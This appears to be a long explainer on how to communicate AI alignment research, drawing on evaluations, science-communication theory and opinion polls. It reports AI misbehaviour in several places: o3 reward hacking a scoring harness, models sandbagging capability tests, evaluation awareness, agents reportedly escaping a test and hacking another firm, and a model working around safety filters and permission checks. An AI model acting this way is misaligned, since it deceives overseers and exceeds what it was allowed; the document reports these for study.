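# Explaining AI alignment research to policymakers, businesses and the public

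## What alignment research studies, and who needs to understand it

AI alignment is the task of making an AI system's behaviour and goals match what people intend or value. Alignment research looks for ways to do this and to tell when a system falls short. People disagree about whose intentions and which values should count, and *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) documents that researchers use the term for several different technical aims. Most of the work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including the language models behind today's chatbots. The results are relevant to decisions by legislators, companies and citizens, few of whom read technical papers.

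### How a model comes to behave as it does

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, and anyone who can read the code can find them. Language models are instead built using deep learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence to which over 100 experts contributed, describes this method. Developers set up a network of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. They then feed it examples, and an algorithm adjusts those strengths, called weights, whenever the network makes a mistake.

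Training has two main stages. In pre-training, developers run huge amounts of text through the network for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which holds a broad range of information but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers refine the model by showing it chosen examples of good answers and by using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The reward may come from people who rate the answers, or from an automatic check that a calculation is correct or a piece of code works.

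A chatbot's behaviour, such as being polite or confidently stating a falsehood, is spread across billions or trillions of weights. Nobody wrote a line of code for it that could be found and corrected, and researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output.

This makes goals hard to specify. Training needs something that a computer can score, and the score only approximates what the developer wants. Predicting the next word, for instance, is only partly the same as giving accurate and helpful answers. Human ratings are imperfect too. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. A model can also learn the wrong behavior even when the reward is sound. Researchers trained an agent in a video game to collect a coin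 that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Researchers call a system misaligned when it acts on, or has learned, something other than what people intended.

Reward hacking is a common form of the problem. A model does this when it scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an example. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a fast version of a small program for a graphics chip. The scoring software had already calculated the correct answer to compare with the model's. o3's program searched the scoring software's workings for that answer and returned it instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled a step that the software needed to measure the real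 running time. The program therefore appeared to be correct and almost infinitely fast. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs by an early version of o3 across one large collection of tasks, and in every run of one task from another collection. The model could see all of the scoring code in the second collection, which may explain much of the difference. METR also thought its counts might be much too low, because each of its two detection methods missed cases that the other caught.

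### Checking what training has produced

Nobody can determine a model's goals by inspecting its weights, so developers and outside testers rely on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do (its capabilities) or tends to do (its propensities). When developers release a model, they publish many of the results in a system card, a document that reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

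Evaluations are useful, but they miss some problems. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between a model's performance in tests before release and its behaviour in the world. In one study they cite, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet their benchmark scores (results on standardised tests) stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. Testers also cannot foresee every use. Researchers have bypassed a model's safeguards simply by putting harmful requests in the past tense. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that a high score would restrict their deployment.

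A good test result is therefore evidence about a model under the conditions of the test. How far the result applies under other conditions is a separate question, and a good deal of money and law now depends on the answer.

### Three people with a decision to make

A legislator voting on a bill that would require developers to test frontier models before release needs to know that a pass is weaker evidence than the word suggests, and that "testing for alignment" does not refer to a single procedure. She does not need to know how to adjust a model's weights. The European Union's AI Act, for example, mentions alignment with human intent and calls for appropriate technical tools, but according to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, its treatment of audits does not distinguish between kinds of alignment. An audit for demographic bias and an audit for a model's ability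 to copy itself may call for very different methods. The legislator also faces what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": a rule passed early may prove useless or harmful, while waiting for firm evidence may leave the public exposed. The decision is harder because capabilities change from month to month, while major laws take years.

A company that wants an AI agent to pay its invoices has a narrower problem. An agent is a model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running code or using websites, to finish a task. Bengio and colleagues, writing about much graver scenarios, emphasize how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can access, and which actions it has permission to take. A finance director can ask about the same things for the invoicing agent. Firmly instructing the agent may not keep it honest. METR tested different instructions on one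 task, running o3 20 times with each. Telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference, and reward hacking persisted in most runs. The result covers only one task and a 2025 model, but it is reason enough to limit the agent's access as well as instruct it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of common ground among AI researchers from around the world, cites polling and research in which safety and risk have become a leading bottleneck to business adoption, especially for agents.

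Members of the public who hear on the radio that AI may escape human control have to decide whether the warning is credible, and whether it should affect how they vote or which products they use. They cannot rerun any experiment behind the warning, but they can ask whether the speaker is describing something that happened or something that might, under what conditions it happened, who else has checked it, and what the speaker stands to gain.

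### From paper to slogan

Policymakers, businesses and the public are unlikely to read the research in its original form. A finding typically starts in a paper, then appears in a post on the developer's website, then in a press report, then in a briefing for officials or executives, and sometimes ends up as a slogan. The order varies. For example, METR first published its o3 results as a post.

Researchers have measured the early part of this route in health news. *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the papers behind them and with 668 resulting news stories. Compared with the papers, about 40% of the releases gave more direct advice, 33% made a stronger causal claim from correlational data, and 36% drew stronger conclusions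 about humans from results in animals or cells.

| Type of exaggeration | News stories exaggerating when the release did | News stories exaggerating when the release did not |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 81% | 18% |
| Inference to humans | 86% | 10% |

Much of the distortion that readers blame on journalists was thus already in the press releases from the scientists' own institutions. Sumner and colleagues found no significant difference in how much news coverage exaggerated and sober releases received, and no sign that caveats, which were rare, put journalists off. The study is observational and covers British health research in a single year, so its percentages do not transfer to AI, but exaggeration plausibly spreads from releases to news in the same way. Alignment's counterpart to the mouse study is the experiment in an artificial setting, from which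 a writer draws conclusions about everyday use.

Suppose the o3 finding passed from the original account to a short post, a press report, a briefing and finally a slogan. The original account gives the overall rate of 0.7%, describes the task on which every run went wrong, mentions that the scoring code was visible, and admits that the count may be too low. A short post would probably keep the striking case and drop the overall rate. A press report would tend to leave out the test conditions and might imply that the model has a mind. In *NLP Meets the World*, a set of recommendations for language-technology researchers who talk to the news media, Wilson (2025) warns that words such as "learn", "predict" and "reason" have technical uses in the field but suggest thought and understanding to everyone else. The briefing may well omit the model's version and date, and with them any hint that the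 next model could behave differently. The slogan would then be "AI cheats". Lost detail can also make a system sound safer, as when a developer's page of mixed test results becomes "independently tested for safety". Sumner and colleagues stopped at the news story, so this account of briefings and slogans is inferred from their length and purpose, not based on a count.

### Telling people and listening to them

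Scholars of science communication have argued for decades about whether more and better information would resolve public disagreement with experts. They use the term "deficit model" for the assumption that the public disagrees because it lacks information, so supplying the facts will fix the disagreement. The impulse to inform the public has a respectable history. Nerlich (2017) found a civic duty argument for it in a 1985 British report on the public understanding of science, that scientists owe an explanation to the taxpayers who fund them.

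Critics, including the sociologist Brian Wynne in the early 1990s, objected to the idea that the public was ignorant and needed only instruction to adopt the proper attitudes. People judge a technology partly by their own experience and values, and someone who understands genetic engineering well may still not want it. The proposed replacement was the dialogue model, which holds that communication should go both ways and that the audience's questions and values should shape the discussion.

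Trench, in *Towards an Analytical Framework of Science Communication Models*, doubts that dialogue ever replaced the deficit model. He finds the deficit model still in use under new names, and finds that what is called dialogue often involves little real exchange. An institution may consult the public mainly to target its message better, in which case it gains feedback but keeps control. Institutions can also turn to dialogue in response to a controversy and lose interest when the controversy fades. In Ireland, protests against trials of genetically modified crops led to a proposal for a "national conversation on biotechnology". The proposal disappeared as the dispute cooled, and in 2004 the government's website for public debate on the subject closed. Trench also cites an objection in principle from Bill Durodié, who argued that nobody can settle the validity of scientific knowledge democratically,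 and that public dialogue may let policymakers avoid responsibility for their own decisions. Defenders of dialogue replied that the public should have a say even earlier, in what scientists study. Trench adds a further model, participation, in which all sides help to set the agenda, and he expects all the models to remain in use.

The deficit model also has defenders, or at least the practice of passing on facts does. The physicist and communication scholar Steve Miller, whom Trench quotes, wrote that the end of the model "does not mean there is no knowledge deficit". *Beyond the deficit model* criticizes colleagues who dismiss any one-way communication as "deficit model", the harshest label in the field. The commentary *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think* (2026) argues that blanket rejection hinders discussion of what different kinds of information can do.

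The sensible way to explain alignment depends on the kind of question. A legislator who thinks engineers write a model's behaviour line by line is missing a fact, and someone should tell her. But how much risk to accept for how much benefit is not a fact that researchers know and the public doesn't. Even the word "alignment" needs discussion in both directions. Nerlich (2025), in *Public engagement with AI*, notes that lay people may take it to mean making AI good or safe in general, while researchers often mean specific technical problems such as reward hacking. She thinks neither side is wrong and wants each to listen to the other.

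### Why alignment is an awkward subject

Other sciences face the same difficulties, but alignment has some extra ones. One is that part of its subject does not exist yet. On evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently, and that the case for concern about later systems rested on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Such judgements go out of date quickly, so an explainer who repeats one without its date misleads people. Another difficulty is that warnings about the future sound like older warnings. *Alignment is hard. Communicating that, might be harder*, a forum post from September 2022, lists among the obstacles to communication that most eras have had stories of coming catastrophe, that the field was new, and that little of its work had passed peer review.

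Experts also disagree about how likely and how severe a loss of control would be. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others dismiss it. Both sides can draw on the same evidence. For example, METR described o3's reward hacking as relatively benign because the model spelled out what it was doing and the hacking was easy to spot. But METR also feared that if developers penalised only the hacking they could detect, training would favour hacking they could not detect.

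People who speak about AI risk also have their own interests. Developers sell the systems whose risks they report, and they control much of the evidence. When METR wanted to know whether o3's intermediate reasoning showed signs of reward hacking, it had to send its detection tool to OpenAI, which ran the tool on 2,752 of METR's past queries and returned 25 examples. Wilson points to research on how corporate money can distort the work of individual researchers and whole institutions. Campaigners have aims too. The 2022 post comes from the effective altruism movement, which ranks AI among the world's most pressing problems. The post's author wants existential risks (human extinction or a permanent loss of control over humanity's future) to take priority over problems such as algorithmic bias. The author also reports a rough consensus in the movement that blunt public talk of AI risk would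 cause havoc. Readers who learn this may reasonably wonder whether advocates choose their words for accuracy or for effect.

People with an interest in a claim may still be right, but their interest makes evidence that outsiders can inspect more valuable. METR put full transcripts of its o3 examples online, so sceptics can read for themselves what the model did.

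## Finding out what each audience already believes

People who hear about alignment for the first time already have a mental model of AI, a picture of how it works that they use to draw conclusions about it. Someone who thinks of AI as a very good calculator will expect it to do what its user asks, and may think a warning about losing control of it is science fiction. An explainer who does not know about this belief is likely to answer the wrong objection. Risk communication researchers have a method for finding such beliefs before anyone drafts an explanation.

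### The mental-models method

A group at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh developed the method in the early 1990s, and others have since used it for problems as different as vaccines and river floods. *Risk Communication*, a handbook by Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, describes a process that starts with a diagram of expert knowledge, continues with interviews and a questionnaire, and ends with a tested text. The aim is to tell people what they need to know but do not already know. According to *Our Mental Models Approach* (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2012), risk communicators violate this seemingly obvious principle remarkably often.

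The team starts with a decision the audience faces and asks some audience members about their goals and options. It then combines what the relevant experts know in an influence diagram. Each factor that affects the outcome is a node, and an arrow joins two nodes when knowing one should change a prediction of the other. For example, an arrow would run from a person's age to their risk of severe COVID-19.

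Next, the team holds open-ended interviews. The interviewer covers the topics in the diagram but lets people talk in their own words, since a multiple-choice form can only offer beliefs that its designer thought of. Fischhoff and Kara Morgan report in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Issues in Science and Technology) that these interviews almost always produce surprises. For example, interviews about radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in houses, showed that people thought it contaminated a home for years, like toxic waste, when householders can readily fix the problem. A leaflet that only stressed the danger would not have corrected that mistake.

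Interviews show which beliefs people hold but not how common those beliefs are, so the handbook's next step is a questionnaire for a larger sample. The team can then rank the gaps between what the public believes and what the diagram shows, and write a text that confirms what people have right, adds what is missing and corrects what is wrong. Before publishing, they ask members of the audience to say whatever comes to mind as they read the draft.

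Sometimes the experts are missing relevant knowledge. Researchers in Kenya wanted to know why farmers rejected a chemical dip that disinfects poultry carcasses. The experts had not realised that shoppers avoided treated birds because they feared the chemicals. When this happens, the team adds the missing factor to the diagram and, if necessary, recruits someone who understands it.

The method is slow, and *The Limits of Science Communication?*, a reply published in Issues in Science and Technology, questions whether it suits global problems such as climate change, where scientists must reach very different audiences without getting to know them. That objection is fair for "the public" as a whole, but weaker for a parliamentary committee or a company's board. Technology may also make the method faster. YouGov has used an AI interviewer to hold open-ended interviews in Britain, in which 32%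 of participants raised misuse such as fraud and deepfakes. However, participants had opted in, and people willing to discuss AI with an AI may be more comfortable with it than most.

Alignment experts disagree about some of the arrows in the expert diagram, which makes the method harder to apply. *The 'Mental Models' Methodology for Developing Communications* (Mayer and Bruine de Bruin, 2014) adapts the method for emerging technologies, where such gaps in knowledge are common. A team working on alignment could mark these arrows as disputed and avoid treating a lay person who takes one side as misinformed.

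### A worked example: "It will only do as programmed"

One survey collected laypeople's reasons for disagreeing with a public statement about AI risk. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* asked 1,101 American adults, recruited online, whether they agreed with the statement and to describe briefly why. It then sorted the answers of the 342 who disagreed by theme, and an answer could count under more than one.

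About 9% of these respondents, or some 30 people, said that humans would keep AI under control. One wrote, "It will only do as programmed." Another said they did not understand why "the computer running the supposed dangerous AI cannot just be shut off". A third thought that companies clearly controlled what AI did, because they had filtered out illegal and sexual content.

Suppose a team wants to address these beliefs for a legislator who must decide whether developers should have to show that they can shut a system down. The outcome in the diagram would be whether people stop a harmful system in time. To stop it, someone has to notice the harm, have control of every computer the system is running on, and be willing to switch it off, which is harder if a hospital or a payment network depends on it. The diagram would also include the system's own behaviour, with an arrow leading to it from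 what training rewarded.

Compared with this diagram, the belief that "it can always be switched off" is partly right. A company can stop a model that runs on its own machines, but only after somebody notices that something is wrong. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Neither company knew at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

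"It will only do as programmed" is more clearly wrong, since developers train a model's behaviour instead of writing it out. A person can hold either belief without the other, so the questionnaire needs a separate item for each. One might ask respondents to mark as true or false the statement that programmers write the rules that decide how a chatbot answers. Another might ask how soon the company would notice if one of its systems began to cause harm. This second question has no single correct answer, but it shows what the respondent expects.

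This questionnaire is necessary because the 30 answers do not show how many Americans think this way. Those who agreed with the statement may also believe that AI does only what programmers tell it, and those who disagreed on other grounds had no reason to mention it. Rethink Priorities recommended a larger survey to measure such misconceptions and an experiment to see whether correcting them changes anyone's mind. It also warned that the reasons people give may be rationalisations.

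If the beliefs proved common, a first draft for the legislator might read: "Developers train AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour, so a system can do things nobody intended. The company can switch the system off if someone notices the problem, the system runs only on computers the company controls, and the company is willing to do without it." The draft does not explain how training adjusts a model's weights, because the legislator's decision does not depend on it.

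The rest of the coding suggests that many sceptics would need a different text. The most common reason for disagreeing, in 36% of the answers, was that other problems were more important. Among younger respondents, 43% gave this reason, compared with 28% of older ones, and climate change came up often. In another 23% of answers, respondents denied that AI would cause extinction, and in 22% they said it was not a threat yet. Several respondents objected specifically to the comparison with nuclear war and might still support some action on AI, so explaining off switches would not address their objection.

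### What people compare AI to

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, used metaphors to examine people's mental models of AI. It asked 12,933 Americans, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?", and had them complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ...". The researchers recruited about 1,000 people online in each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024. The sample closely matched the American population in gender, ethnicity, education and age. The team used software to group the 11,790 valid answers by meaning, then refined the groups by hand into 20 common metaphors.

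No single metaphor dominated. Of the answers, 10% compared AI to a tool, 10% to a brain, 9% to a search engine, 8% to an assistant, 8% to a robot, 7% to a computer and 5% to a library. Only 1% compared it to a god and 0.5% to a thief. Over the period, computers and search engines became less common, while assistants, teachers and friends became more common. The team counted a metaphor as human-like when a language model rated "he" or "she" a more probable substitute for "AI" than "it". The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34%, and the average warmth of the metaphors rose by 41%.

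These comparisons would lead people to different mistakes about alignment. About 31% of answers compared AI to a tool, search engine, computer or library. These do nothing until somebody uses them, which makes it hard to imagine a system that pursues an unintended goal. Someone who thinks of AI as a friend or teacher can easily imagine such a system, but may also assume it has human motives. Few participants described anything like training. One compared AI to a dog that learns tricks for rewards, which is close to reinforcement learning, but only 2% of answers compared AI to an animal of any kind.

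Metaphors and the perceptions the researchers drew from them explained only 21% of the variation in people's trust in AI and 18% of the variation in their willingness to use it. The question was about AI in general, and the last answers date from August 2024, so we can learn little from them about how people picture agents that act on their own for hours.

### Experts are not simply the public with more facts

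Comparing the public's answers with those of experts may not show what the public doesn't know. *What Do You Think About AI?*, in Communications of the ACM, summarises an April 2025 Pew Research Center report that made this comparison. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults from a randomly recruited panel and 1,013 experts drawn from authors and presenters at AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found that 51% of the public and 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. It also found that 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

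The gap does not show that the public has misunderstood the technology. Pew counted anyone whose work or research relates to AI as an expert, whether or not they knew anything about alignment. People who build AI may also gain more from it than people who fear for their jobs. The two groups gave nearly the same answers on regulation, with 58% of the public and 56% of the experts worrying more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

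Researchers nonetheless tend to blame ignorance, as in the deficit model. Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the magazine about a University College London survey in which AI researchers attributed low public trust to low AI literacy. Her institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 British adults and found that views varied from one use of AI to another and did not depend on technical knowledge. The survey did find gaps in awareness, as 61% had heard of large language models but only 18% knew that AI might help decide who is eligible for welfare benefits.

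### How wording moves an answer

Polls on AI and human extinction appear to contradict one another, mainly because they ask different questions. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans that April how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 Americans the same month how likely extinction was within a set period. Three more pollsters covered the subject in autumn 2026: Quinnipiac University (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), Public First for Politico (reported in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity*, 2026), and Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post (reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

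| Poll of Americans | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Their concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | The likelihood that AI causes extinction within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | The likelihood that AI causes extinction within 10 years | 9% at least moderately likely |
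| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | The single most likely cause of extinction, from a list | 4% chose AI |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Their concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Public First, in The Blaze, September 2026 | The risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% moderate, significant or almost certain |
| Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | The risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high |

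A campaigner could accurately quote the 73% and a sceptic the 33%, although both figures come from the same few weeks. Part of the difference comes from the word "concerned". Rethink Priorities pointed out that people who say they are concerned may be reporting how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Phrases like "could potentially" also make it easy to agree. In December 2025, 75% of British respondents told YouGov they were concerned that AI "could eventually" pose a threat to humanity. Almost any view of the future allows for that possibility.

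How a poll describes AI may also affect the answers. Early in 2023, Monmouth University described AI to its respondents as computers that can think for themselves, and only 9% expected it to do more good than harm. In the Rethink Priorities poll, which didn't describe AI this way, 48% expected more good than harm. Rethink Priorities suspected that the description explained the difference but could not be sure, because its own poll had also offered more answer options. Its question about pausing some AI research mentioned that some technology leaders opposed the idea, and 51% supported a pause, compared with 58 to 61% in YouGov's polls.

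Poll results also depend on whether people have the option of not answering. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that The Straits Times reported, 39% of Americans said AI was having a negative impact on society, 11% said positive, and the other half were unsure or did not answer. A few weeks later, Ipsos asked whether AI was good or bad for society in a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post. Almost everyone picked a side, and 57% said bad. Because so many more people gave an opinion in the second poll, the two figures don't show that negative opinion rose by 18 points.

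### What changed after the summer of 2026

The OpenAI incident and a series of public warnings from AI researchers gave pollsters a reason to ask about AI again in the autumn. Only repeated questions can show whether opinion changed, and Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run data on AI is rare. Among the pollsters who repeated their questions, some found little change, while YouGov reported a quick rise in concern.

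In September 2026, 53% of respondents told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, which the pollsters called little changed from March. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, 39% said AI was having a negative impact, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since the question was first asked in March. But the September poll had 1,277 respondents, and a three-point difference between samples of that size can easily arise by chance. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), published in August, gives Pew's latest figures. About half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, much as in the 2025 report, although concern among young adults was rising.

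YouGov's polls point to a clearer shift. In a poll of 18 to 21 September, reported in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in Britain the same month, after a week of public warnings.

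In May 2026, 71% of Americans told the Economist and YouGov that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In October, the AP-NORC Center found 64%, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The gap is not evidence that concern fell over a summer of hacking by AI agents, because the two organisations used different questions, samples and methods.

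Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. The share concerned that AI could end the human race fell at first, from 46% in April 2023 to 43% that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a figure of 36% from a survey at the end of 2024 that used almost the same wording. According to YouGov, concern was rising again between March and June 2025.

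By September 2026, worry about AI ending humanity had also become partisan. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. The latest figures in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* are 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives. The two readings are years apart, so the change can't be attributed to the summer of 2026, but an explainer can no longer assume that liberals and conservatives begin with similar levels of concern.

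People also report acting on the warnings. In a British poll by Opinium, reported in LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, almost one in four said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings. These are people's own accounts of their behaviour and its cause, and records of use would be better evidence.

### Concern, salience and understanding

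A person can worry about AI without ranking it as an important issue, and can do either without knowing how it works. How highly people rank an issue is called its salience. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, measured both concern and salience by surveying representative samples of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), two of whose authors work for the foundation, reports that around 60% were concerned about losing control of AI. Yet people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

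The contrast was sharper among 3,008 American voters polled by the magazine The Argument in May and June 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. The title overstates this result, because voters who chose two more immediate problems may still care about AI. A question about daily life measures people's feelings more directly. In the Rethink Priorities poll of April 2023, 72% said they worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects.

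Understanding is harder to measure, and pollsters often just ask people how much they know. In the survey at the end of 2024, 49% of those who claimed to know a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% overall. An earlier YouGov poll found this concern among 63% of people who often used AI tools and 37% of those who never did. Worried people may read more about AI, so neither result proves that knowledge causes concern. But both are evidence against the hope that familiarity will reassure people. The results also do not show that the people who were concerned understand alignment, because nobody tested their knowledge.

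A survey before an alignment campaign should include at least one question each about perceived risk, voting priorities and knowledge of how AI works. Researchers could ask how likely people think it is that developers will lose control of an AI system in the next ten years, which issues they will consider when they vote, and whether programmers write a chatbot's rules by hand. A campaign that changes only the answers to the second question has drawn attention to AI without teaching people anything about it.

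### Smaller audiences

National polls are a poor guide to what a legislator or an executive believes. Some surveys do include employers. Researchers at King's College London surveyed over 4,500 students, young adults, employers and members of the public. *Mass unemployment, civil unrest* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that seven in ten were worried about the economic effects of job losses from AI. But an employer's worries about the economy don't show whether she thinks a firm instruction will keep an AI agent that handles invoices honest.

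For an audience this size, the interviews from the mental-models method can replace the poll. Someone preparing a briefing for a committee could ask a few of its staff to explain, in their own words, what happens when a developer tests a model and what a pass means. The finance director could describe what she expects the agent to do when an invoice doesn't match an order, and how she would find out if it did something else.

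## Deciding what policymakers need to know about AI systems

An expert diagram of everything that affects how an AI system behaves would be far too large for a legislator to use. The mental-models method shortens it by keeping only the facts that someone needs to avoid a mistake in a particular decision. For the decisions that legislatures now face, this leaves a short list. It differs a good deal from what courses and frameworks usually cover under AI literacy (the knowledge and skills needed to judge claims about AI systems and make decisions about them).

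### What lawmakers ask about

In April 2026, a subcommittee of the US House Oversight Committee invited AI executives, academics and companies that use AI to a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". The news agency AP reported that each lawmaker there aired anxieties about the technology, but these had little in common. James Walkinshaw of Virginia worried that federal workers might be giving sensitive government data to chatbots. William Timmons of South Carolina asked whether it should be illegal for AI systems to use a person's likeness in pornographic images. Yassamin Ansari of Arizona raised AI's energy consumption and its use in the war with Iran, while Eric Burlison of Missouri asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

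Two questions were more closely related to alignment. John McGuire of Virginia feared that an AI system could stop American forces from taking lethal action because a model had reached a "moral" conclusion against it. Eli Crane of Arizona asked whether anyone on the panel believed the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied that he didn't think AI would kill us. He still wanted the government to fund safety research seriously, because people need to know much more about how the models work.

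These questions came from one roundtable, and AP chose which ones to report, so they may not represent the concerns of Congress as a whole. But anyone who plans to brief lawmakers on alignment should expect them to divide their attention between alignment, energy use and local jobs, which is one reason to keep the list short. Another reason is that a few facts about how AI systems work are relevant to several of these questions, including some that aren't about alignment.

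### Seven facts and the decisions that need them

McGuire's worry shows why it matters that developers train a model's behaviour instead of programming it. A defence committee that wants a model to stop refusing orders may find that there is no rule for the supplier to delete. The supplier can train the model further or change its instructions, but must then test whether the refusals have stopped and whether anything else has changed. Training also leaves behaviour that the developer does not want. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company's monitoring caught rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases, together with very rare ones in which the model launched helper agents with permission checks turned off, made up less than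 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored.

Legislators also need to distinguish what a model can do (its capabilities) from what it tends to do (its propensities). A model that can break into a bank's network may never try to, and a much weaker model may cheat whenever it gets the chance. A committee that confuses the two may take a report on one as reassurance about the other. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mainly for capability, which it considered the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models, though it expected alignment to matter more as capabilities improve. It concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but this did not show that the model behaved well. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. The cheating also made the model's capability harder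 to measure. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

Suppose a bill would protect developers from lawsuits once their models had passed an approved test. Its sponsor needs to know that a model can pass the test and still be unsafe. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) notes that Anthropic acknowledges current evaluations cannot identify every potential failure before release. A very clean result can also be ambiguous. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and disclosed overt misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse misbehaviour. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR could become more worried, since the models might have learned to evade detection. The bill would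 give a developer the same protection whether its training had removed the faults or produced a model that hides them.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, also weakens tests. Anthropic examines what happens inside its models during the simulated scenarios of its main alignment test, and has another AI model score each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's recognition of a test appears to have shaped a concrete choice. In a November forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) writes that Anthropic reported scores of 6 or more for 32% of transcripts with Claude Opus 5, 36% with Opus 5.5 and 43% with the newer Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or even in which direction, the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. An agency that compares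 two models by their test scores alone could therefore prefer the one that is better at spotting tests. The agency would do better to require developers to report how a model's behaviour changes when it believes the situation is real.

Policymakers also need to know that a product's safeguards are separate from the model beneath them. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to everyone, with filters that block certain requests about biology and cybersecurity, and gives vetted users access to Mythos 5.1, with looser filters. On most interfaces, when a filter flags a cybersecurity request to Fable 5.1, an older model answers it. Fable 5.1 therefore performs nearly the same as the older model on such tasks, although its weights have the strongest cyber capabilities of any model Anthropic had released by then. A lawmaker who saw only Fable 5.1's results might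 see no need for rules to protect the weights from theft, while one who saw only Mythos 5.1's results would overestimate what an ordinary customer can do. Safeguards can also fail while the model stays the same. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's post, recounts that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its filters that it had not noticed earlier.

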